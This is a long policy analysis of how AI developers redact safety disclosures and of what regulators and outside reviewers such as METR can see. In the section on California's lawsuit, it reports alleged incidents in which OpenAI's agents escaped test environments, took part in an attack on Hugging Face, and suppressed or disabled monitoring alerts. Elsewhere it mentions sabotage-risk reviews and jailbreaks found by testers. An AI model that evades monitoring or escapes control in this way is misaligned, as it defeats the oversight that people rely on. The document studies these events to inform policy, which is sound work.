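Hattingh warns in a 2025 article that these exemptions could make later, stricter laws easier to challenge. If states let AI companies withhold any trade secret, however important it is to public safety, the companies may come to expect that treatment. They could then argue, as the tobacco companies did, that a stricter law takes property they had reasonably relied on.

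Hattingh proposes a public-interest exception under which a company could not withhold information as a trade secret if disclosing it "is necessary to reasonably inform the public" about catastrophic risks or the measures against them. The company could still redact that information for security reasons, and it could keep secrets that matter less to the public. Hattingh also wants developers to submit their trade-secret redactions, with reasons, to the state attorney general, who could challenge them. The company could suggest another way to convey the information.

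Some US states already limit trade secrecy in this way. California denies it to certain health and safety data, and Pennsylvania can require disclosures about storage tanks that affect public health or the environment, even if they reveal trade secrets. But the proposed wording is vague, and the developer would be the first to judge what the public needs. The exception would probably achieve little without the power to challenge redactions.

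*Monsanto* is the best reply to the warning that a secrecy exemption could harden. After Congress changed the rules in 1978, Monsanto could not reasonably expect new data it submitted to be kept secret beyond what those rules provided. A state that regretted its exemption could likewise announce a new rule, and earlier expectations of secrecy would mostly protect information submitted before the change. A cigarette recipe may stay valuable for decades, but developers change their safeguards within months, so after a year or two many of the protected secrets would describe systems no longer in use.

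*Philip Morris* weakens this reply, because the companies in that case defeated a rule about future disclosures even though they had no promise to rely on. But the decision doesn't bind courts in California, and AI companies have no comparable tradition to support them. Hattingh's prediction is plausible for secrets that last, such as a general method of training classifiers, but less plausible for thresholds or lists of rules. A more certain and immediate problem is that an unqualified exemption lets a company lawfully remove the one passage on which its whole safety argument depends.

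### Why the market doesn't force disclosure

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately developed a well-known argument in 1981 that good companies will disclose without any law. In an example with ten developers, their safeguards stop 10%, 20%, and so on up to 100% of attacks. Customers value each developer by that percentage but can't observe it. If all ten are silent, customers assume the average, 55%, so the developer at 100% gains by publishing its result. The average of the remaining nine is 50%, so the developer at 90% publishes next. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst developer is silent, and customers can infer that its safeguards stop 10% of attacks.

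Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that disclosure can stop partway if it gives away something valuable, a loss he called a proprietary cost. Suppose that publishing hurts each of the ten developers as much as a 20-percentage-point drop in customers' valuation. The developers at 50% and above still publish. The four at 10–40% stay silent, and customers value them at their average, 25%. The developer at 40% prefers this, because publishing would leave it with the equivalent of only 20%. If the loss rises to 45 points, only the developer at 100% publishes, and the other nine, including the one at 90%, stay silent.

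A developer that stays silent about its safeguards can truthfully say that it is protecting trade secrets, and customers can't tell whether it is also hiding poor ones. A rival gains little from knowing how long the developer takes to repair its safeguards, so withholding that figure is more suspicious than withholding the classifier's training data.

Unravelling also requires conditions that the AI market mostly lacks. Customers must be able to trust the published result, but outsiders can rarely check a claimed failure rate. Customers must also know that the company has the information. Anthropic did not mention the contractors' missing classifiers in February 2026 because it didn't know about them, so customers could not have inferred from its silence that it was hiding the problem.

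The most serious difficulty is that customers may not care enough about safeguards. The victims of a biological attack would mostly be people who had never bought anything from the developer, whereas customers notice when the model refuses harmless requests. Some might even prefer a model with weaker safeguards. Companies can profit from revealing qualities that their buyers want, but they gain much less from protecting everyone else.

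### The danger of a written record

Companies also have a legal reason to stay silent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that a developer may avoid documenting its models' risks because the record "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". To win a negligence case, a plaintiff generally has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. An internal memo about an unfixed jailbreak would help show that the company could have foreseen the danger.

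Redacting a public report does little to protect a company from liability. In a US lawsuit, each side can usually demand the other's relevant internal documents, including passages removed from the public report. Secrecy might keep people from learning that they have grounds to sue, but once they sue, the company is safer if those documents were never written. Fear of liability can therefore reduce what a company knows about its own safeguards as well as what it publishes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that this fear may be one reason why some developers don't respond to jailbreak reports.

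Liability can also encourage companies to test their systems. A company may be negligent if it never looks for weaknesses, and a record of thorough tests and quick repairs is useful evidence of care. A company is in the worst position if it has recorded a serious problem and done nothing about it. This gives companies a reason to fix problems, but also a reason to avoid finding those that would be expensive to fix.

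Developers take the prospect of lawsuits seriously. In April 2026 OpenAI testified in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to the most advanced AI, though it backed away after public criticism. Anthropic had opposed the bill from the start. These positions don't show why a company redacted a particular passage, and outsiders usually can't tell whether the motive was fear of lawsuits or fear of competitors.

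Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Anthropic's biological and chemical bounty programme forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks without the company's consent, even after they are resolved. This secrecy has some security justification, since other companies' models may still be vulnerable. But that is also a reason to warn those companies, and the terms don't clearly allow participants to do so. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that the confidentiality agreements protect the reputations of the companies that impose them more than they protect the public.

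### Safety as a competitive asset

If one company makes a better chatbot, its rivals' customers can switch to it. Attackers can switch too, but they look for the weakest safeguards. Suppose two models are equally capable, but the safeguards fail against 5% of attackers on one and 50% on the other. Well-informed attackers will choose the second. Lowering the first company's failure rate to 1% would hardly affect the total risk, while giving its existing safeguard design to the second company might cut that risk by as much as 90%.

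A company that wants to reduce the danger to the public therefore has good reason to let rivals copy its safeguards. But a company that must give away everything it learns may still spend less on learning. Congress partly addressed this problem for pesticides in 1978. It let the public read most of the safety data, but gave the company that had paid for data on a new ingredient ten years of exclusive use. A rival that relied on other data within fifteen years had to offer compensation. This arrangement depended on the agency's power to refuse registration to a rival that didn't pay. Nobody needs a registration to run a classifier, so AI developers would have to rely on patents or voluntary licences.

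Members of the Frontier Model Forum have chosen a more limited form of sharing. Their information-sharing agreement, announced in 2025, covers vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A company that receives a warning about a jailbreak doesn't need to know how the sender's classifier works, which removes much of the conflict between security and trade secrecy, at least for specific weaknesses.

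Sharing a fix for a jailbreak is harder than sharing the jailbreak itself. A company that learns about a jailbreak may still take months to find a fix that its competitor already has. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to exchange data for improving safeguards too, much as companies share crash data from self-driving cars. The agreement also can't protect models whose developers are outside the Forum, and attackers can use those instead.

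Developers can share more when they have a strong enough reason. In 2026 the US government reportedly suspended access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch over an alleged jailbreak for cyberattacks. Anthropic then opened a programme that lets researchers report such jailbreaks without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers may publish their findings after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. Anthropic also worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating the severity of these jailbreaks.

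Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure, more than the severity of the risk, explains why the biological programme remains much more restrictive. The danger may explain part of the difference, since a software company can patch a flaw after an attacker learns about it, but nobody can patch a human body. But the danger doesn't explain why the public can't learn how much the Forum's members use their agreement. The members could publish how many jailbreaks they passed on and how long recipients took to fix them without describing the jailbreaks or the classifiers that now block them.

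## What the law lets companies redact and what regulators receive

SB 53 has applied to the largest AI developers in California since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, a voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. All three make companies publish something about their safeguards but let them withhold trade secrets and information that attackers could use. They differ most in whether a government office can read the withheld information.

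### What companies have to publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers "frontier models", broad-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a framework that describes how they identify dangerous capabilities, apply mitigations, use outside assessors, protect model weights and manage the risk from models they run internally. With each new model they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outsiders were involved. A system card can serve as this report.

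Catastrophic risk here means only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful supervision, or a model that evades control.

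The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced the original text of New York's law with a close copy of California's SB 53. One difference is that a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject. The redaction clause, in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), matches California's almost word for word.

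The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, contains the EU's rules on disclosing safeguards. Companies have to comply with the AI Act whether or not they sign the code, and signing is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A signatory's framework has to explain how much risk the company accepts and which safeguards it would need at each level of risk. The public gets only summaries of this framework and of the company's reports on its models, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

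| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company publishes | A framework, and summaries of risk assessments with each new model | The same, with a more detailed framework | Summaries of its framework and model reports, where necessary |
| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The same | Keeping safeguards effective, protecting sensitive commercial information |
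| What it must say about a redaction | Its character and justification, as far as the reason for secrecy allows | The same | Nothing specific |
| Who has the full text | The developer, which must keep it for five years | The same | The developer and the EU's AI Office |
| Procedure for contesting a redaction | None | None | None for the public |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

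### How tightly the redaction clauses bind

In both states a redaction must be "necessary" to protect one of the listed interests. The developer decides what is necessary, and neither law gives anyone an express right to see the redacted text. Only the attorney general can seek the penalties. A framework with unjustified redactions might count as a failure to publish a "compliant document", but the attorney general would probably have to subpoena the redacted passages to prove it. Developers must keep the full text for five years, so it should still be available during that time.

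The duty to explain a redaction is also weak, because it applies only as far as the reason for secrecy permits. A label such as "public safety" may be enough. Two of the ten redactions in Anthropic's February chapter had no label, but even that may have been lawful. This duty covers documents that a developer publishes to comply with the law, and neither state requires anything as detailed as Anthropic's risk report. A company could satisfy the law with a short summary and redact its longer, voluntary report however it liked.

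Companies can also leave information out of a summary without redacting anything, as Anthropic did in February. Neither state's list of required contents includes how often the classifiers fail, how long repairs take or which channels the safeguards cover. These omissions hinder a reader trying to estimate F more than the trade secret exemption does.

Developers in both states may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, whether or not the statement appears in a required document. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances are exempt. Anthropic's February report rated its biological risk "very low" but did not consider the contractors who used its models without classifiers. The mistake looks honest, so any case would probably depend on whether it was reasonable not to have checked the contractors' access.

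A large developer can also face a penalty for breaking its own framework, which makes its promises enforceable but gives it a reason to promise little. Many frameworks already rely on the unmeasurable thresholds that Stelling and colleagues criticised, and a prosecutor would struggle to show that a company had broken a promise to keep risk "acceptable".

### What a confidential filing contains

A confidential filing is meant to give officials information they can act on for the public, while keeping it from attackers and competitors. How well this works depends on what the filing must contain.

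California's filings go to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

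None of this gives the office the evidence behind a public chatbot's safeguards. The law doesn't require developers to send the office their unredacted frameworks, classifier test results or a list of exempt customers.

The definition of an incident is narrow too. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about also counts, as does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

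Anthropic's eleven months without classifiers on its contractors' platforms would probably not have counted as a critical safety incident under SB 53. The company found no harm, and the cause was a software setting rather than a deceptive model. The law's definition of "deployment" also excludes access that a developer gives a third party mainly to develop or evaluate a model, which seems to describe the contractors' work. SB 53 doesn't define "internal use", but Anthropic might have had to mention the platforms in a summary of the risks from such use. However, the company had never assessed those platforms, so it had no assessment to summarise.

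New York requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours, but it defines an incident the same way California does. New York's office must agree to any change in the quarterly schedule for summaries, while California lets the developer choose the schedule.

The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, receives considerably more. Under the code, signatories send it their unredacted framework, and every update to it, within five business days of confirming each one. Updates must list the changes and the reasons for them. Signatories also report the measures they have implemented for their models. They must reassess their framework if they have reason to think their safeguards have become materially less effective, or if a near miss suggests that the risk is unacceptable. Anthropic's discovery of the contractor gap would fit that provision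 much better than California's definition of an incident.

The chapter by Samwald and colleagues formally covers only models, but signatories accept that a risk assessment should also consider the software surrounding a deployed model, because it can affect how well the safeguards work. Under the code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This may slightly reassure companies that fear creating evidence for a lawsuit, though a plaintiff could still use the facts in the report. The code also states that companies may lose or overwrite relevant information if they start keeping records only after an incident.

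### Who else can read it

California's Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general may share incident reports and reports from employees with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but they must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. The provision doesn't mention the summaries about internal use. New York lets its office share both incident reports and internal-use summaries with other government bodies.

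Journalists and researchers can't obtain these documents through public-records requests because both states exempt them. In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to keep such information confidential. The EU's general rules on access to documents let the Commission withhold them to protect commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. American state laws on frontier AI have no such public-interest test, although Hattingh's proposed exception for trade secrets would be similar.

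Employees can report what a filing leaves out. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger that they reasonably believe their company poses. Because the law covers only employees with those responsibilities, it probably doesn't help an outside vendor's contractor who notices that a classifier is off. Its special protections also don't cover someone who goes to a newspaper. Connecticut adopted protections for frontier-model whistleblowers in May 2026, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.

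### Whether officials can judge a safeguard

SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports, but not to test safeguards or employ anyone who could. The office's normal work gives it little reason to have specialists in jailbreaks or classifiers. New York has gone further, putting the work in a dedicated office within its Department of Financial Services and charging large developers for the cost. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), the state's attorney general also announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November. A regulator with its own funding can more easily hire technical staff, although it must compete for them with the companies it regulates.

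Even expert staff would have trouble judging a safeguard from a summary. If a developer reported only that its classifiers had stopped 95% of test attacks, they would need the details of the test to interpret the figure. The AI Office is better placed to ask for those details because it has the full framework, but a framework describes a company's procedures and may contain little evidence of how well they worked.

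New York's office could close some of the gap by itself. The New York State Senate authorised it to consider further reporting and publication requirements, including a requirement that developers send it their frameworks. The office could ask developers for unredacted copies, as the EU does, and perhaps for a table showing which safeguards run on each channel. Officials could use the table to spot a channel with no safeguards without understanding how a classifier works.

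### When a regulator knows and says nothing

California must publish a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed from January 2027, and New York must do so from 2028. Both states have to anonymise and combine the information, and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. Because there are so few large developers, officials may have to be vague to avoid identifying one. A reader could learn that there were six incidents but not whether any involved the model they use.

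How strongly a regulator's silence suggests that safeguards are sound depends on how likely the regulator is to find and publicise a flaw. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's safeguards have a 20% chance of containing a serious hidden flaw. If the regulator would find and publicise such a flaw half the time, its silence lowers that chance to about 11%. If it would do so only one time in twenty, the chance falls to just over 19%, so the silence is almost worthless as evidence. California's arrangements are probably closer to the second case, because its emergency office doesn't receive most of the relevant evidence.

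A silent regulator may still do some good. It can press a company to fix a weakness before attackers learn of it, and it can compare what the company files with what it tells the public. But outsiders can't tell whether the regulator is satisfied, is still worried, or has never read the file. Companies might even benefit from this confusion by saying publicly that they report to the state.

### California's suit against OpenAI

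During an investigation, OpenAI acknowledged to the office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that it had lost control of AI agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta made this public in November 2026. The figures come from the state's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on the 16th of that month, and no court has ruled on its allegations.

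The California Attorney General's suit against OpenAI centres on a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part over roughly two and a half days. *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on its public models but deliberately omits or removes them when it trains models and experiments with them. It says OpenAI had assured the public that it ran these experiments under strict control and constant oversight. The state alleges that the company instead ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped the test environment, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

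The pre-mitigation tests that Bowen and colleagues recommend require turning safeguards off, so doing this is not necessarily careless. During the test, however, the isolated environment and the monitoring must provide all the protection. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, points out that laboratories often run more advanced models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than their public products have. The public therefore could not learn about this danger from a reassuring account of ChatGPT's classifiers.

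OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press). The company also pointed to its stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it has published since July. Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own disclosures, including its report in October that internal agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

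OpenAI may have had no duty under SB 53 to report most of the 80 incidents, because a loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone or meets another part of the definition. The suit instead relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law. The state wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and payment of up to $2,500 by each defendant for each violation of the competition law. The total would depend on how the court counts violations.

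Secrecy was in dispute before the case began. The complaint says OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is accurate, OpenAI withheld from the regulator, while under investigation, some of the information that confidential channels are supposed to provide. Boone quotes Bonta's claim that the true extent of the violations "is unknown due to OpenAI's lack of transparency".

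A lawsuit gives the state a stronger tool, because a judge can order OpenAI to produce documents and can read disputed passages privately. Those documents could include monitoring logs, early warnings and the internal policies that the state says OpenAI broke. But the two sides normally exchange such documents under a protective order, and the public doesn't see them unless someone files them with the court. Under California's rules, filed records are open by default, but a judge can seal them after finding an interest that overrides the public's right of access. A trade secret or an unrepaired weakness might qualify. The parties could also settle before much evidence reaches a courtroom.

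The case may also affect disclosure because the state's claim that OpenAI misled people depends on reassuring statements the company chose to make. If California wins, other developers will have good reason to check such statements, but they may also make fewer of them or word them more vaguely. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, so they can't stay completely silent, but it does less to prevent vagueness.

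### Federal law and proposals for change

Congress has not replaced the state laws with a national one. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and it lets California accept compliance with equivalent federal rules on incident reporting. AI Law Wiki's *News April 2026* (2026) lists two bills in Congress: a bipartisan AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, introduced in March, and a GUARDRAILS Act that would repeal what the site calls Trump's AI moratorium.

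Meanwhile, states have passed their own laws. New York opened its registration portal for developers on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Illinois has passed a law modelled on those of California and New York. Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that Governor JB Pritzker blamed Congress and the president for being unwilling to pass something similar. Edinger (2026) explains in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* that the Illinois law starts in 2027 and adds a yearly audit of developers' safety practices by an independent third party. Private auditors could do some of the technical work that state offices may lack the staff for.

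Narayan proposes that New York share confidential safety reports with other states through an existing platform for financial regulators. This would require no new law, and states would not each have to discover the same weakness separately. A small state could also draw on a larger state's judgement. But sharing the reports more widely would increase the risk of a leak, and the public would learn nothing directly. Sharing also can't improve the reports themselves, so states that receive a thin summary would learn little from it.

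In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for much stronger federal rules, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the laboratories, and government power to block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Evaluators inside a company could look at logs and ask about forgotten channels, which a state office can't do with a quarterly summary. Whether the public would learn more depends on what the evaluators could publish.

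David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called this plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term means regulation that ends up benefiting the companies it is supposed to control. Rich developers can pay for evaluators and withstand delays more easily than a new competitor, and they have the expertise to influence the technical standards. An evaluator who depends on a laboratory for access may also become reluctant to criticise it.

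This objection is stronger against a power to block training than against a duty to disclose. SB 53 and the RAISE Act already exempt developers with revenue of $500 million or less from most of their requirements, and a company of any size should be able to list its own channels cheaply. Being forced to publish a classifier's design would cost a developer more, and would invite the kind of constitutional claim that *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes. Requiring companies to report failure rates, repair times and coverage to the regulator in full would avoid most of that conflict, because those figures have little value to a competitor. Companies would still have reason to resist, since the figures could embarrass them or help a plaintiff.

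## Outside reviewers who see the unredacted evidence

State officials mostly receive summaries, and the public receives even less. Developers can also invite private specialists to read the full evidence and publish an opinion on it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and "reasoned conclusions" about the risks.

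Readers then have to trust the evaluator instead of the company. That is an improvement only if the evaluator saw the important evidence and was free to publish its opinion.

### Anthropic's procedure

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 8 July 2026, includes a procedure for external review. Anthropic calls it an experiment because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for this kind of work.

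Anthropic employees draft the risk report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve it and decide whether the assessment is adequate. The company sends the report to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and within a week of doing so, it sends the report to the outside reviewer. A reviewer who finds the argument poor can therefore embarrass the company but can't overrule it. Anthropic hopes reviewers will finish before the board and the Trust consider the report, and says it may require this later.

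The public version may contain redactions. The policy lists grounds for them, such as intellectual property and public safety, but only as examples, so the company could cite others.

An external review is mandatory only when the Trust requests it or when two conditions are both met. First, the report must cover a "highly capable" model, one that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason.

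The second condition is that the report is "significantly redacted". This means the redactions remove information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important in judging the overall risk, so that someone with only the public version "could not meaningfully assess" whether they agree with the conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each decide that a report meets this condition. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted text and can object if they think the report is significantly redacted. Until July, the policy promised the unredacted text to all staff with regular clearance.

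Neither condition mentions weapons. If a model could greatly help a terrorist and Anthropic blacked out all its evidence about the classifiers, the policy still wouldn't require a review unless the model also crossed the research threshold or the Trust asked for one. Anthropic says it is working towards reviews of all its risk reports, but the guarantee is weakest for the chapter on weapons, which relies most on secret safeguards.

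Anthropic picks the reviewer after consulting its board, and the Trust must approve the choice. The reviewer needs experience with tests for dangerous capabilities and with the ways those tests can mislead. The people doing the review and their superiors must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there. The policy also says a reviewer's revenue and reputation should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies.

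The reviewer gets an almost unredacted report, and the company expects to answer some follow-up questions. Since July, the company has been able to divide a report among several reviewers, as long as each section goes to at least one of them.

The reviewer then assesses the argument and applies four tests to the redactions:

- Scope: what kind of material is missing, and how much of it.
- Justification: whether the reviewer agrees with the reasons given to the public.
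- Balance: whether the cuts weigh the company's legitimate interests reasonably against society's interest in transparency.
- Materiality: whether the missing text matters to any substantive disagreement between the reviewer and the company.

The materiality test has a gap. If a reviewer agreed with Anthropic only because of something in the redacted text, the test as written would not require the reviewer to say so publicly.

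Reviewers may not reveal confidential information, such as a model's architecture, size or cost, in the published review. Otherwise the policy lets them publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review.

### METR's judgement of the redactions

METR, the evaluation organisation, first reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) is a fuller example. It covers the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe.

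METR read five passages missing from the public version. Anthropic had labelled four of them as intellectual property and one as a matter of public safety. METR mostly accepted the labels, though it found that one of the four contained commercially sensitive information rather than intellectual property. It concluded that publishing any of the five would have some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, but it thought part of one passage could be released with little downside.

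This is good evidence that the redactions in that report were not hiding bad news. But METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave other information out of the report entirely, and that information mattered more. METR asked more than two dozen questions, and the private answers changed several of its judgements, while the redacted text had little influence on its conclusions.

An automated scan that checks whether training tasks reward a model for seeking power had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, but Anthropic told METR that staff had done a basic check of those themselves. After learning this and other details about the scan, METR downgraded its objection from significant to minor. Anthropic also told METR that an experiment on secretly completing forbidden side tasks had methodological problems, so Opus 4.6 was probably worse at this than the company had reported. This made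 METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors.

METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it objected to several steps in the argument. To show that Opus 4.6's abilities were limited, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Five had at first answered that this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after the company followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them. METR also said it would have been less confident in its overall conclusion if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

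Anthropic revised its report after seeing the first draft of METR's review, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. METR published reviews of both versions of the report and recommends the earlier review because it covers the report as first submitted. If reviewers published only their final opinion, a company could submit a weak argument, fix it in private and get credit for the fixed version.

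In May 2026 METR published its review of the February report's section on automated research, which it found did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had again relied on a small staff survey, and its summary counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could replace researchers. From the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, so reporting only that METR agreed with Anthropic would make the report seem better than it was.

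The public can learn little from either review about F, the chance that the safeguards fail to stop someone who wants a weapon. METR reviewed arguments about what the models might do on their own and how fast they might advance research. A reader who knows only that outside experts reviewed Anthropic's risk reports could easily assume that those experts had checked the classifiers.

### Biological evidence with and without access

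SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, has published its own report on a recent Anthropic risk report. Such an assessor can request the non-public data behind a conclusion and ask follow-up questions of the people who reached it.

In September 2026 a group of outsiders tried to assess, from public evidence alone, Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the very scarce specialists needed to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. They agreed that this was probably right but found several weaknesses in the evidence. The conclusion depended heavily on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom had judged how much the model could help with chemical weapons.

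They also questioned a test in which the model and human participants designed RNA sequences. The people had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and an allowance of text that would cost a customer about $50. The group estimated that the people had received 2–10 times as many resources as the model, so a model with a larger budget might have scored higher.

Careful readers can evidently find a good deal without privileged access. But they couldn't read the experts' notes, check whether the experts had disagreed, or rerun the test with a bigger budget. These readers found it "highly concerning" that Anthropic had reported no outside check of this finding, although it had given outsiders a version of the model to assess other risks.

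This dispute was about what the model can do, which outsiders with access to Mythos could partly test. Reviewing the classifiers in the same way would have been harder. The group could have criticised a published bounty programme, but it could not have found out which customers were exempt or how long repairs had taken.

### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models and safeguards under voluntary agreements with developers. Their staff produce new evidence by attacking the system themselves, whereas a reviewer of a risk report mainly judges evidence the company has chosen and written up.

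In 2025 Anthropic gave both institutes prototypes of its classifiers, versions of its models with some protections removed, and information about the design. The testers found universal jailbreaks and other weaknesses, and the company changed its safeguards in response. OpenAI has made similar arrangements. A tester who can switch off one layer at a time can find out whether the same trick beats two layers. Calculating F requires that information, and the ordinary product doesn't reveal it.

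Governments also have knowledge that private reviewers lack. Intelligence agencies may know who is trying to acquire a weapon and where those people usually get stuck, and some details of weapons design are classified. A government tester can therefore judge whether a leaked answer would have helped anyone. Developers also have less reason to fear that a government laboratory will take their classifier design to a competitor.

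The public learns much less from this than the developer does. The institutes usually send detailed findings to the company, which may then summarise them in its system card. If the company reports only that government experts found flaws and that it fixed them, the public can't tell how many hours the experts needed, whether they stopped because they ran out of time, or how much worse the next flaw might be. Voluntary access also lets a developer decide which systems to submit and when. Governments have their own interests too, since they want their national AI industries to succeed and some are customers, as the US government is for Claude Gov.

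### Who controls the reviewer

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund criticise the first version of Anthropic's review rules, from February 2026. They object that the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, while the rules require independent review only under narrow conditions. Anthropic argues that hardly any organisations can do the work. Williams and Freund reply that a commitment to hire reviewers would encourage people to set up such organisations.

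Since April the Trust has had the power to request a review and approve the reviewers. It had not requested one when the August report came out, which described how classifiers had been off for eleven months. The Next Web put external review first among the things that would settle the questions the report raised, and thezvi thought the Trust should at least request one next time. The omission mattered less because METR later reviewed two sections anyway. But those reviews happened because Anthropic agreed to them, and the Trust's unused power gives the public little assurance of a review in a year when the company might not agree.

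METR's latest review also shows a problem with letting the company decide when review is mandatory. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, found that the risk of catastrophe from the models covered by the August report was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold", while Anthropic had concluded that they had not. That appears to be the same threshold that makes a model "highly capable", since the August report describes the doubling of AI progress as a potential early warning.

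The threshold is also hard to apply. On 8 July, a week before the date the August report covers, Anthropic clarified that it would not count a steady overall pace of progress as crossing the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. The company said it wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration. That may be a sensible aim, but a reviewer who would have drawn the line elsewhere can't make the review mandatory.

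Confidentiality terms can weaken a review even when nobody invokes them. For the March review, Anthropic could redact METR's text and veto the entire review. METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how the company had trained Opus 4.6. Anthropic still had a veto in October, when Jurkovic and colleagues published METR's review of the August section on misalignment. They made minor changes after hearing from Anthropic but did not alter their conclusions.

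A secret veto would make published reviews misleading, because the public would see only the ones that the company could tolerate. Anthropic reduced this danger in March by letting METR tell people that it was working on a review, so people would have noticed if a veto had stopped the review from appearing. Under better terms in place by November, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. That right also covers the case that the policy's materiality test omits, in which a reviewer agrees with the company because of secret evidence.

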